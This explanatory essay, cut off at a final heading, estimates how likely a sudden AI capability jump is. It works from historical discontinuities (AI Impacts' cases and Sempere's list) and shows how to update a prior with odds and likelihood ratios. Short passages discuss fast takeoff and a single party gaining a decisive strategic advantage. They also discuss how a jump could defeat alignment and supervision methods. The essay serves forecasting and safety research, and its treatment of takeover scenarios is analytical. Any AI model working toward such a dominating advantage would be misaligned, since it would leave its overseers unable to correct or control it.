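# Estimating the Probability of a Sudden AI Jump from the History of Technology

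## What a jump is and how a prior is updated

A sudden AI jump is a single advance that raises the capability of AI systems far above what earlier progress had led observers to expect. Researchers disagree about how probable one is. One way to estimate the probability is to count how often other technologies, from bridges to explosives, leapt far ahead of their own trends, use that frequency as a starting probability, and then revise it for whatever is particular to AI. Some forecasters think the historical frequency should largely determine the answer, and others think it is close to irrelevant. Both groups need the same few definitions and the same arithmetic rule for revising a probability.

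The main source of cases is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of historical case studies by AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI. The group last updated it substantially in 2020.

### Measuring a jump

A jump (AI Impacts' own word is "discontinuity") happens when one particular advance pushes a measure of progress well above what its past trend predicted. The unit of size is years of progress, meaning the time the old trend would have needed to get as far. AI Impacts explains the measurement with an invented case. Some technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, but five years did pass in the meantime, so the jump is 95 years:

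size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ old yearly gain − years since the last value

The subtraction at the end is there so that catching up after a stall doesn't count as a jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that a technology that stalls for a hundred years and then makes up all the missing progress at once is only back where the trend would have put it.

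Estimating the old yearly gain takes the most judgement. AI Impacts' researchers assume that a trend is linear or exponential unless it very clearly has some other shape, and they take the average pace between two chosen points instead of fitting a line through all the points. They require at least two earlier points before measuring anything. As they move forward through the data, they keep the old pace as their forecast after one surprising advance, but after two in a row they generally accept that a faster trend has begun.

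These choices can greatly change the measured size of a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if we assume that ship size grows exponentially. But the warships used for comparison had grown more like a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and against that curve the ship was 11 or 13 years early.

AI Impacts records only jumps of more than ten years. It calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of at least 100 years large, so the invented case above falls just short of large. It also calls a jump robust if a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from an established trend. This label exists because old data are often sparse. For example, AI Impacts' series on book production in Western Europe has one reading every fifty or hundred years, and with readings that far apart, a point a century ahead of the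 best guess should not be surprising. Large robust jumps matter most in what follows, and ten events in the collection produced one.

A jump always belongs to a particular measure. Nuclear weapons were roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were progress at all in cost-effectiveness. "Will AI jump?" is therefore an incomplete question until somebody says what is to jump: a test score, the price of a given task, one company's share of world wealth. The ratings of the best chess programs show how modest a visible kink can be. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts their 2007 advance at a bit over five years, too small to make the list. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work.)

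The definition excludes two kinds of event. The first is a measure rising from zero, as the number of scooters of a new brand does on the first day of production. Such an advance amounts to infinitely many years of progress and is no use for forecasting, so AI Impacts sets it aside. The second is an abrupt gain in skill partway through an AI system's training, the process in which it learns from data. Katja Grace, one of the investigation's primary authors, explained in a remark quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* that she usually has in mind one finished system doing much better than its predecessor, so an abrupt gain during training interests her only if it produces that result.

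### Jumps, faster trends and fast takeoffs

A jump in level is easy to confuse with a change in the growth rate. The *Great Eastern* was a jump with little change in the growth rate: by many measures, some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Land speed records improved by 1.8 miles per hour per year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 afterward, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series. Splitting the series into several shorter trends does yield a few jumps, the largest of 25 years. A jump and a change in growth rate can also happen together. In 1987 a new ceramic superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance, beat the temperature trend by 140 years, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Changes in growth rate have their own frequency, so a forecaster has to count them separately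 from jumps.

Fast takeoff is the broader idea that AI will pass from modest to overwhelming capability suddenly, with little warning from intermediate systems. Writers define it differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test, in which takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for past periods in which the economy doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. He found two, the later of which ended around 3000 BC. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that even Christiano's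 "slow" takeoff would be extremely rapid by historical standards. Takeoff speed is also separate from the arrival date, since AGI could come soon and capability could still rise gradually from there.

A fast takeoff does not require a jump. If AI systems speed up AI research, each improvement might come only a little sooner than the one before, and progress could still accelerate until it is very fast. AI Impacts concedes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a jump, though people living through it might find it hard to tell the difference.

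The feedback loop also makes it important to choose whether to measure progress against time or against inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking on how to build AGI without severe harm, assumes that general AI capability will rise fairly smoothly with its inputs, meaning computing power, data and research effort. It does not assume that capability will rise smoothly over time. If AI came to do expert-level AI research, according to the paper, there would be a significant chance of a large jump over time, because research effort would have surged while progress per unit of effort stayed on trend. The paper cites AI Impacts' cases as evidence that jumps are rare, but those cases only loosely match its assumption, because AI Impacts measured progress against time and some of its jumps, most obviously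 the atomic bomb, came with a surge of spending. The historical frequency is therefore probably too high, if anything, as an estimate of how often progress jumps relative to inputs.

### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If 5 out of 100 comparable technologies had seen a large jump over a period as long as the one in question, the base rate would be 5%. A forecaster who knew nothing else about AI could use that 5% as a prior, the probability held before considering evidence specific to the case. AI Impacts describes its project in these terms, with past prevalence as the baseline and AI-specific evidence as the reason to adjust it.

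The frequency depends on which technologies count as comparable. All technologies, software alone, or only fields that spend heavily to improve a single measure would each give a different figure, and no formula determines which group AI belongs to.

A prior is easiest to update as odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 5% prior has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a jump is coming than if none is. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds.

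new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With a ratio of 4, odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19. Converting back, 4 ÷ (4 + 19) is about 17%.

Counting cases shows why this works. Take 1,000 technologies, of which 50 will jump. Suppose a warning sign appears in 40% of those that jump and 10% of those that do not, a ratio of 4. The sign then appears in 20 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950. Of the 115 technologies with the sign, 20 will jump, which is again 17%. Multiplying the probability directly would have given 20%, which is close, but the error grows with the prior. With a 30% prior, multiplying the probability by 4 gives an impossible 120%, while multiplying the odds by 4 gives 63%.

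The same evidence leads to very different places from different priors:

| Prior | Ratio of ¼ | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% | 51% |
| 20% | 6% | 50% | 83% |

Two people who agree entirely about AI can still reach very different probabilities of a jump because they counted past jumps differently. A forecaster who starts at 1% needs evidence about five times as strong to reach the same probability as one who starts at 5% and updates on a likelihood ratio of 4.

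A likelihood ratio depends on how well the evidence fits the alternative as well as how well it fits a jump. Rapid progress in AI fits a coming jump, but gradualists, who expect capability to follow visible trends however steep, also predict rapid progress, so on its own it has a ratio not far from 1. Features that AI shares with most technologies in the reference class have the same weakness. For example, people sometimes expect a jump because developers can copy a finished AI system cheaply. AI Impacts replies that nearly every product is costly to develop and cheap to reproduce, so the historical frequency already reflects any effect this has.

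The other mistake is to count overlapping arguments as separate evidence. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 16 and raise a 5% prior to 46%. If the second mostly restates the first, its ratio given the first is close to 1, and the probability stays near the 17% that the first gives alone.

### Why anyone wants the number

Some plans for advanced AI make sense only if a jump is likely. AI Impacts describes two scenarios that such plans address. In one, a single party gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. In the other, the outcome depends on the moment somebody deploys a system unlike any before it. Both arguably require a large jump, so the more probable a jump is, the stronger the case for preparing for them. If a jump is likely, it is also worth researching how to prepare for one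 or get warning of one, and the date at which present trends reach human level becomes less informative.

Whether a decisive lead requires a jump is disputed. One common view is that jumps are rare, so no project will out-innovate the rest of the world, and rivals only slightly behind will always be able to counterbalance the leader. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes this inference, arguing that a leader might pull away even during continuous growth. A self-review, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, reports that a key argument in the original had an important flaw and offers an improved version. A low probability of a jump therefore makes a decisive lead less likely but does not rule it out.

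Safety work depends more directly on the probability of a jump. Because Shah and colleagues expect no large jump relative to inputs, they can test their methods on each generation of systems and plan only for the capabilities that the next several steps in scale might bring. Their approach can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. They accept that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, until full protection becomes impractical. *takes on takeoff* describes how a jump would affect research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Findings from before the jump might not apply to the systems after it. Methods in which one system supervises a slightly smarter one would become unreliable, and the time between a first alarming incident and a catastrophe could disappear.

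Rapid progress would cause some of this trouble even without a jump. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that a self-sustaining acceleration would leave less time to put safeguards in place and could turn small technical leads into large gaps in power between firms or states. An estimate of the probability of a jump therefore covers only part of what people fear from rapid progress.

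The calculation runs in this order:

1. Choose a historical sample of technologies and count the jumps in it.
2. Turn that frequency into a probability for a stated period, usually by way of a yearly rate, the chance of a jump in one year if none has happened yet.
3. Narrow the estimate to the kind of jump that would matter for AI.
4. Multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for each feature of AI, and each part of its record so far, that sets it apart from the sample.
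5. Decide how much weight the historical starting point deserves.

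## Choosing the historical sample

Forecasters can estimate a base rate for jumps from two main samples. AI Impacts collected technologies that somebody suspected of having jumped and checked them against historical data. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, took a list of technologies compiled by others for other purposes and judged how many had jumped. AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 32% of its trends. Sempere found a "big" jump in 24% of his technologies and guessed that 8% would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

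### AI Impacts' collection of suspected jumps

AI Impacts began by asking people for examples of sudden technological jumps. Discover magazine reported that the group would pay $50 to $500 for strong ones. AI Impacts also asked on Facebook and Quora and in private, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It collected about ninety suggestions. The researchers took these one at a time, looking for measures that the supposed jump should have affected and continuing if they found data. They never started or never finished investigating around fifty of them.

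They left out measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, but otherwise followed no formal selection procedure. They wanted to know how easy it is to find large jumps and when such jumps tend to occur, and they thought a proper frequency count would be hard because good data are so rare. They warn that their set is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

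The finished collection has 21 case studies containing 38 trends. AI Impacts found a jump of more than ten years in 20 of the trends and one of at least 100 years in 15. Altogether 63 separate events produced these jumps. As Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, breaks them down, ten events were both large and robust, five were robust but smaller, and the other 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to be very surprising. These are the ten:

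| Event | Year | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
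| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

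Grace expects more work to correct many details. She would not be surprised if the list changed by one or two events, but she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

Several entries depend heavily on the choice of measure. The telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. It counts as a jump of two thousand years because the researchers timed a message of 140 characters. The 1919 flight counts as a large jump because aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years but could not set a transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to cross the ocean at its top speed of about 30 miles per hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. For airspeed alone, AI Impacts found only one jump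 of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a jump of 19 years.

The 32% figure comes from 12 of 38 trends. Three of the 12 count because of the Pyramid of Djoser, since the group tracked the tallest structure in three ways that coincide that far back. Two more count because of the *Great Eastern*, once for cargo capacity and once for weight. Counting areas of technology instead gives 9 out of 21, or 43%. Either way, the cases are not very independent, because four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic.

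AI Impacts says that the 32% could at best inform an upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary trend has a large robust jump somewhere in the stretch of history examined. The selection clearly pushes the figure up, but short stretches and poor records push it down, so it is not a strict upper bound. The image-recognition trend, for example, had only two years of competition results before AlexNet, the 2012 program that the researchers wanted to test. A real jump with poor records fails the test for robustness or never enters the collection. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* includes the Haber process, the first energy-efficient way of making ammonia for fertilizer. The group had classified it, then withdrew the verdict because of a complication with the data.

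The selection effect is probably by far the largest of these, since nearly every case entered the sample because somebody already thought it had jumped. Even so, the exercise moved Grace towards thinking that jumps are more common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but later suggestions were better, and the team also found jumps where it was not particularly looking for them.

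### Sempere's list

Calculating a base rate requires a denominator, and the AI Impacts collection does not have a natural one. In October 2020, Sempere, who had already suggested cases to AI Impacts and studied ship sizes in detail, tried to supply one by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The list's editors were presumably not thinking about jumps, so they had no reason to favour technologies that had one. Sempere read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and decided whether it had jumped and, if so, whether the jump was small, medium or big.

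Sempere (2020) published his verdicts and reasons in a table in *Added techprior database*. He marked 19 technologies as having had a jump, 13 as possibly having had one and 18 as probably not. Twelve of the jumps were big, which gives the 24% (12 of 50), though he marked one of the twelve, the transistor, as "maybe".

His list is a more ordinary mixture than AI Impacts' collection, with aviation and nuclear weapons but also condoms, roller coasters and the portable gas stove. It also includes perpetual motion machines, which don't work, and nanotechnology, which he thought had hardly started. Dropping those two gives 12 out of 48, or 25%, so odd entries like these make little difference.

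The lack of measurement matters more. Sempere did not calculate years of progress for anything or define "big" numerically. He did this deliberately because he wanted a prior for all jumps, including those that nobody has data on. The prior therefore depends entirely on his reading of 50 histories, several of them in fields he knew little about, such as chromatography and bladed weapons, which he described as "pretty unknown" to him. He suspected that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many, and suggested pooling the judgements of many people.

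The list has biases too. Sempere mentions that Wikipedia's editors may favour technologies that come easily to mind and are familiar to English speakers. A technology also has to be fairly important before anybody writes its history, and important technologies may have jumped more often than forgotten ones. Some entries overlap, so the 50 rows contain fewer than 50 independent cases. Rockets and spaceflight are separate rows, for example, and one of the two jumps he credits to radio is the fall in price when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, though the transistor has its own row.

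To compare his result with AI Impacts' large robust jumps, he assumed that a more thorough investigation would confirm about a third of his twelve. That leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%. He thought this might be too strict, because requiring robustness excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor or ambiguous records.

### Putting the two samples together

A researcher at AI Impacts replied that the one-third assumption seemed reasonable, though possibly too high, and explained how the two percentages relate. AI Impacts had in effect passed technologies through a funnel with five stages:

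1. all technologies;
2. candidates, which somebody had brought to the group's attention as possible jumps;
3. strong candidates, which still looked promising after a little research;
4. jumps, which the data showed to be more than ten years ahead of trend;
5. large robust jumps.

The 32% is the share of stage 3 that reached stage 5. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of stage 1 that would reach stage 3, because he started from an unselected list and did a little research on each item. Multiplying the two (0.24 × 0.32) gives just under 8% for the share of stage 1 that would reach stage 5. This 8% is a much better starting figure than 32% for the chance that a technology picked without regard to jumps will at some point show a large robust jump.

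The researcher then checked the second factor, 32%, against the eight of Sempere's fifty technologies that AI Impacts had already investigated. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big and one as a "maybe" of medium size. AI Impacts had confirmed three, all large and robust. Excluding the "maybe", that is 3 out of 7, or 43%. By this measure 32% is too low, and using 43% instead raises the product to about 10%.

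Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to show a difference. If the true pass rate were 32%, the chance of exactly two confirmations out of eight would be

28 × 0.32² × 0.68⁶ ≈ 28%,

where 28 is the number of ways to choose two cases from eight. The chance of exactly three works out at 27%. Two and three are about equally likely, so he took the result as a sign that he was in the right region. The same formula puts the chance of three or more at 50%. The check is a weak one, however, since it would hardly have caught a bad assumption. With a true pass rate of 15%, three or more confirmations would still turn up about one time in ten, and with a rate of 60%, three or fewer would turn up about one time in six. Applied to Sempere's twelve, pass rates of 15% and 60% give final shares of 4% and 14%.

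The researcher also pointed out that the sample behind the 43% mixes whole fields, such as robotics, with single products, such as condoms. A field contains many technologies, so it could easily have a jump somewhere inside it even if jumps were very rare. If that is what happened, the rate for any one technology is substantially lower than the rate for fields. The researcher found it plausible to treat AI as a field, in which case the higher rate would apply. But a jump somewhere in AI might be a jump in diagnosing cancer, which matters much less for safety than a jump in predicting geopolitics.

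Sempere doubted that breadth makes much difference. A broad field has more places where a jump can happen, but each one moves the whole field less. It also attracts more money and talent, and improving all of aviation by 1% may be harder than improving candle-making by 1%. He then divided his list into 21 broad fields and 29 narrow ones. In the resulting file, published five days after the main table by Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, the share of big jumps is the same:

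| | Broad fields (21) | Narrow fields (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Big jump | 24% | 24% |
| Medium jump | 29% | 10% |
| Small jump | 14% | 28% |
| None | 33% | 38% |

The effect of breadth appears only among medium jumps, where there are six cases against three. With groups this small, the sample could miss a real gap of twenty percentage points between broad and narrow fields in the share of big jumps. The sorting was also partly intuitive, and the size labels were inconsistent. The main table lists the transistor as big and the diesel car as medium, while the later file reverses them. Both are narrow fields, so the totals are the same.

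### Sampling error and judgement

With 50 cases, chance alone leaves a wide margin of error. For 12 out of 50, a standard 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates under which such a count would not be surprising, runs from 14% to 37%. For 4 out of 50, it runs from 3% to 19%. The second interval is too narrow because the 4 is an estimate, found by multiplying 12 by an assumed one third, and the interval leaves out the error in that assumption.

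Disagreement about individual cases is a bigger problem. A critic who expected AI progress to be gradual reviewed all twelve big entries, asking whether each was the kind of jump that should make one in AI seem more likely. He admitted he knew very little about most of the subjects.

| Entry | What Sempere had in mind | The critic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The Wright brothers | Rise from zero, with little effect at the time |
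| Nuclear weapons | The atomic and hydrogen bombs | Rise from zero, but with a huge effect |
| Petroleum | Take-off from about 1850 | Probably growth in use |
| Printing | Gutenberg's press | Counts |
| Spaceflight | The space race | Rise from zero |
| Rockets | Spinning rockets, better nozzles, the V-2 | Sounds relevant, but needs numbers |
| Aluminium | Cheap refining processes | Probably counts |
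| Radar | Wartime development | More effort brought more progress |
| Radio | Marconi, then cheap transistor sets | Fast progress from frequent innovations |
| Automobile | Ford's speed of production | Few people had yet tried to speed it up |
| Polymerase chain reaction (copying DNA) | The invention itself | Probably a rise from zero |
| Transistor | The MOSFET | Not a jump |

Whether the MOSFET, a type of transistor invented in 1959 and later the basis of integrated circuits, counts as a jump depends on the measure. Sempere's case for a jump was that the MOSFET could be made far smaller than its predecessor, even though it performed worse in its early years. The critic replied that a technology has not jumped if it starts out slower and less reliable and takes decades of further work to show its advantage. Another commentator looked at computations per dollar, probably the measure most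 people care about, in a series the economist William Nordhaus published in 2007. In that series, the pace of improvement hardly changed around 1959.

Whether the Wright brothers' flight counts as a jump depends on when aviation started. Sempere dates aviation from 630 BC, so he sees their flight as a break in a very long history of slow progress. The critic saw it as the start of powered flight, a rise from zero, which the definition of a jump excludes. The same objection seems to apply to nuclear weapons, but they still qualify if the trend is the energy released per unit weight of explosive, which had a long record before 1945. AI Impacts used that measure and got one of its clearest cases.

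The disagreement about petroleum concerns the difference between use and ability. People had used petroleum since antiquity, and consumption began growing rapidly in the 1850s. The critic argued that consumption of any product can rise sharply when it replaces a worse one, and that nobody before 1850 had been trying to maximise the amount of petroleum burned. A jump in the ability to heat a house or travel a long way would have been more interesting. By analogy, a sudden increase in the number of people using AI systems would not show that the systems had suddenly become more capable.

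Sempere and the critic both count the printing press as a jump, but AI Impacts does not count it as a robust one. Grace found that the price of books dropped sharply after the press arrived, but an equally large drop had come not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. Book production was ahead of trend in that period by about as much as in nearby centuries. Its growth rate did clearly change, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43. Sempere thought it absurd that a test for jumps should miss the printing press. He had also explained the jump as the transfer of an existing Chinese technique to an easier alphabet. Another commentator pointed out that European printers had almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, and Sempere then marked his explanation as probably wrong.

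By the critic's verdicts, three of the twelve entries count (printing, rockets and aluminium), or four with nuclear weapons, which is 6% or 8% of the full list. The 8% matches Sempere's reduced estimate only by coincidence, because the two tests pick different cases. AI Impacts rejects printing as not robust and accepts nuclear weapons without hesitation. A more generous judge could add Sempere's nine medium jumps to the twelve big ones and reach 42%. The estimate therefore ranges from 6% to 42% depending on judgement, a wider range than chance produces. If a forecaster updates on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, a 6% prior becomes 20% and a 42% prior becomes 74%.

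Pooling many people's ratings, as Sempere proposed, would help with careless or eccentric labels, but it would do little to settle the main disagreements, which are about what should count. Two raters who both know the history of petroleum thoroughly can still disagree about whether a surge in use is a jump. The critic thought 24% was a fair estimate of the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but he objected to applying that figure to AI.

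### The hindsight objection

One critic raised a more basic complaint, that the distinction between jumps and smooth progress is nearly useless. With enough data and hindsight, a researcher can find a measure on which almost anything was continuous. The number of coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, and by the same reasoning so did the Industrial Revolution. The world can still be caught without warning when a few specialists watch some number rise but don't know what it will lead to. The critic suggested asking whether a development was abrupt for other large groups and how they made decisions. For example, ships improved steadily for European shipbuilders but abruptly from the Aztecs' point of view.

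Sempere replied that he had not smoothed away any jumps. He called radar a jump even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each a little less bad than the last, because the whole sequence was so fast. Radar also met the critic's own test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. If he had been too ready to see continuity, he would have put some true jumps in his lower categories, and 24% would be a lower bound. He conceded that the complaint might apply to parts of AI Impacts' work, such as its treatment of printing.

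His answer defends the count but doesn't address the critic's alternative question. Neither sample records how surprised governments, armies or rival firms were, and a steady trend that only specialists track could be just as dangerous as a jump.

AI Impacts' method limits hindsight by extrapolating at each date from earlier data only. But hindsight can still influence the choice of curve when the researchers depart from their usual straight lines and exponentials. They found no jump in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, but the critic who went through Sempere's twelve entries noticed that this finding relied on a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. He agreed that progress was gradual but would not have chosen that curve in advance.

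Hindsight can also make smooth progress look abrupt, because people remember history by its famous inventions. Grace looked for a jump caused by penicillin in the record of syphilis and found none. Deaths in the United States fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use, and it was not much more effective than its predecessor, though far less unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, a machine for removing seeds, was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but American cotton production was growing just as steeply before it appeared. Encyclopedia articles tend to give the famous version of such stories. That may be why AI Impacts confirmed only three of the eight technologies it shared with Sempere, and it is a reason to think that his 24% overestimates the share of technologies that measurably jumped.

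### What a better sample would need

Grace ended her account of the AI Impacts work with a list of open questions, including what a more random sample of trends would look like. Sempere's list is one attempt at an answer, but it samples technologies and does not measure their trends. He suggested repeating the exercise with entries from timelines of computing, which would give a reference class closer to AI. A full answer would combine the strengths of both projects by choosing the technologies and their measures before looking at the data, and then calculating years of progress for each.

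Her other suggestion was to study the sizes of all the steps in a trend, including the small ones. Large jumps are so rare that even 50 technologies supply only a handful, whereas a single well-recorded trend may contain hundreds of ordinary improvements. If the sizes follow a recognisable pattern, researchers can use the common steps to estimate how often the rare ones occur. Suppose a measure has improved 200 times, with 20 of the improvements worth more than one year of progress and 2 worth more than ten. Improvements above ten years are then ten times rarer than those above one year. If that pattern continued, about one improvement in 1,000 would be worth more than 100 years. Scores on machine-learning benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems, would suit this approach because they are dated and numerous.

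The AI Impacts data are a poor basis for estimating the probability of a sudden AI jump. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 39 of them were equal to 100 years or more. That share is probably so high in good part because AI Impacts searched for spectacular cases and because early records are sparse.

Even with good data, the extrapolation assumes that large jumps are bigger versions of small ones. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives ranged from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT and relied on a physical process that no earlier explosive in the record had used.

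## From a frequency to a probability

To turn a count of past jumps into a probability, a forecaster has to choose what to divide it by. AI Impacts published figures for four units (the trend, the year, the new data point and the amount of progress), ranging from 0.1% to 32%. All four are based on the same 14 large robust jumps, which came from only ten events because some events affected several trends at once.

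| Unit | Calculation | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Trends with a jump ÷ all trends | 12 ÷ 38 = 32% | Chance that a trend jumps at some point in a stretch like those examined |
| Year | r = jumps ÷ years, averaged over trends; for T years, 1 − (1 − r)^T | r = 0.1%, so 1% over ten years | Chance of a jump within a set period |
| New data point | q = jumps ÷ data points, averaged over trends; for n points, 1 − (1 − q)^n | q = 1.4%, so 13% over ten points | Chance that the next few records include a jump |
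| Progress | Progress made in jumps ÷ all progress, averaged over trends | 14% | Chance that a technology first passes a given level in a jump |

### What each unit measures

The 32% isn't tied to any particular length of time. It comes from histories ranging from two years of image-recognition contests to roughly 350,000 years of altitude records, so we can't use it as it stands to estimate the chance of a jump in the next decade.

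The yearly rate can be used to calculate the chance of a jump within a set period. If the chance of a jump in one year is 0.1%, the chance of none is 99.9%. The chance of none in ten years is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, so the chance of at least one is 1.0%. Multiplying 0.1% by ten gives almost the same answer, but this shortcut becomes inaccurate at higher rates and over longer periods. At 2% a year for 50 years, it gives 100%, while the correct figure is 64%.

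The first two rows of the table are compatible, because a trend with a 0.1% chance of a jump each year takes about 385 years to reach a 32% chance of at least one. Whether jumps count as rare depends on whether the rate is per year or per trend. AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low" on a page written before it had finished counting, and that description fits 0.1% a year much better than 32% per trend.

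Counting by data points instead of years makes the forecast depend on how often new results appear. Most data points in these trends are new records, and a jump rate of 1.4% per record gives a probability of 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or 13%, over ten records. Comparing 1.4% per data point with 0.1% per year suggests very roughly that the trends in the collection gained a data point every 14 years. AI tests produce records much faster. For a test with a new record every month, this method gives a 16% chance of a large robust jump in a single year, compared with 0.1% using the yearly rate.

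That gap is a reason to distrust the unit for AI. Suppose a developer splits one big release into five small ones with the same total gain. Each release is less likely to be a jump, yet the calculated chance of a jump rises almost fivefold because there are five data points. The 1.4% is probably also too high for the trends it came from. AI Impacts gathered many of its series by searching online for readily available data, and it was most thorough about the periods that mattered for a suspected jump. Ordinary records are therefore more likely to be missing than spectacular ones, which shrinks the number of data points it divides by.

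The last unit suits questions about a level of capability, such as matching human experts at some task. In superconductors, for example, the warmest known superconducting temperature rose from 4 kelvin in 1911 to about 125 kelvin in 1988, and the 1987 jump took it from about 35 to 93. That jump covered 58 of the 121 degrees gained, so a temperature picked at random from the range would have had a 48% chance of being first reached in the jump. It was in the jump that researchers reached 77 kelvin, at which liquid nitrogen can be used for cooling, but they had reached 20 kelvin well before. Averaged over AI Impacts' trends, the share is 14%, which Grace gives as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust jump.

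The 14% is higher than the 1.4% because each jump covers roughly ten times as much progress as an ordinary data point. The 14% also doesn't indicate when the level will be reached. A forecaster who gives AI a 50% chance of reaching some level within ten years would give it about a 7% chance of getting there in that time through a large robust jump, assuming that jumps are no more common on fast routes than on slow ones.

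A jump's share of a trend's total progress depends on where the record ends and on the scale. In a record of explosives that stops at the first nuclear weapons, the jump accounts for more than 99.9% of all progress on an ordinary scale and about 85% on a logarithmic one, where equal steps mean equal multiplications. Adding later, stronger bombs would shrink both shares. One trend with a share near 100% adds 2.6 percentage points to an average over 38 trends, which is a large part of the 14% average. The choice of scale matters little over the whole collection, where the average is 14% on an ordinary scale and 16% on a logarithmic one.

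All four figures are too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts mostly examined suspected jumps. A rough correction starts from the group's separate figures for trends that had a large robust jump, which are 0.2% a year, 4.9% per data point and 38% of progress. The two samples together suggested that only 8% of technologies ever have such a jump. If so, extending the first two figures to ten years and ten records and multiplying all three by 8% gives about 0.16% for ten years, 3% for ten records and 3% for a given level. The correction assumes that when ordinary technologies do jump, their jumps are as frequent and as big as those in AI Impacts' collection.

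### Averaged rates and pooled rates

AI Impacts also gives a yearly rate of 0.02%. The researchers got the earlier rate of 0.1% by dividing jumps by years separately for each trend and averaging the results, leaving out trends where they had examined only one development. They got 0.02% by dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years in all the trends.

Three of the trends show why the methods disagree. Superconducting temperature had one large robust jump in about 100 years, which is 1% a year. Explosives had one in about 1,000 years, or 0.1%, and structure heights had one in about 12,000 years, or 0.008%. The average of the three rates is 0.37%, while pooling them gives 3 jumps in 13,100 years, or 0.02%. The average is higher because it weights every trend equally, so a single jump in a short record raises it a lot. Pooling weights every year equally, so the longest record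 largely determines the result. The researchers warn that their pooled rate depends heavily on how many thousands of years with poor early data they include.

The two published rates also seem to cover different things. The 0.1% is explicitly for large robust jumps, while the pooled rate is for "discontinuities" without qualification. If the pooled rate covers all 88 jumps of more than ten years, the trends must total about 440,000 years, which is plausible because the group's altitude record alone starts around 350,000 BC. If it covers only the 14 large robust jumps, the trends would total 70,000 years, which is too short to include the altitude record. Assuming it covers all 88, the pooled rate for large robust jumps alone is about 0.003% a year, some thirty times lower than the averaged 0.1%.

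Neither method suits a forecast about a modern technology, because both count years such as 350,000 BC, when hardly anyone was trying to reach greater altitudes. Pooling only recent years makes more sense. Eleven of the 14 large robust jumps happened after 1800. The 38 trends cover at most 220 years each between 1800 and 2020, or 8,360 years in total, so the pooled rate since 1800 is at least 0.13% a year. It would be higher if we could leave out the years before the newer trends began. The averaged 0.1% is therefore a much better guide to recent history than the pooled 0.02%, although both come from a collection of suspected jumps.

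### How long technologies waited

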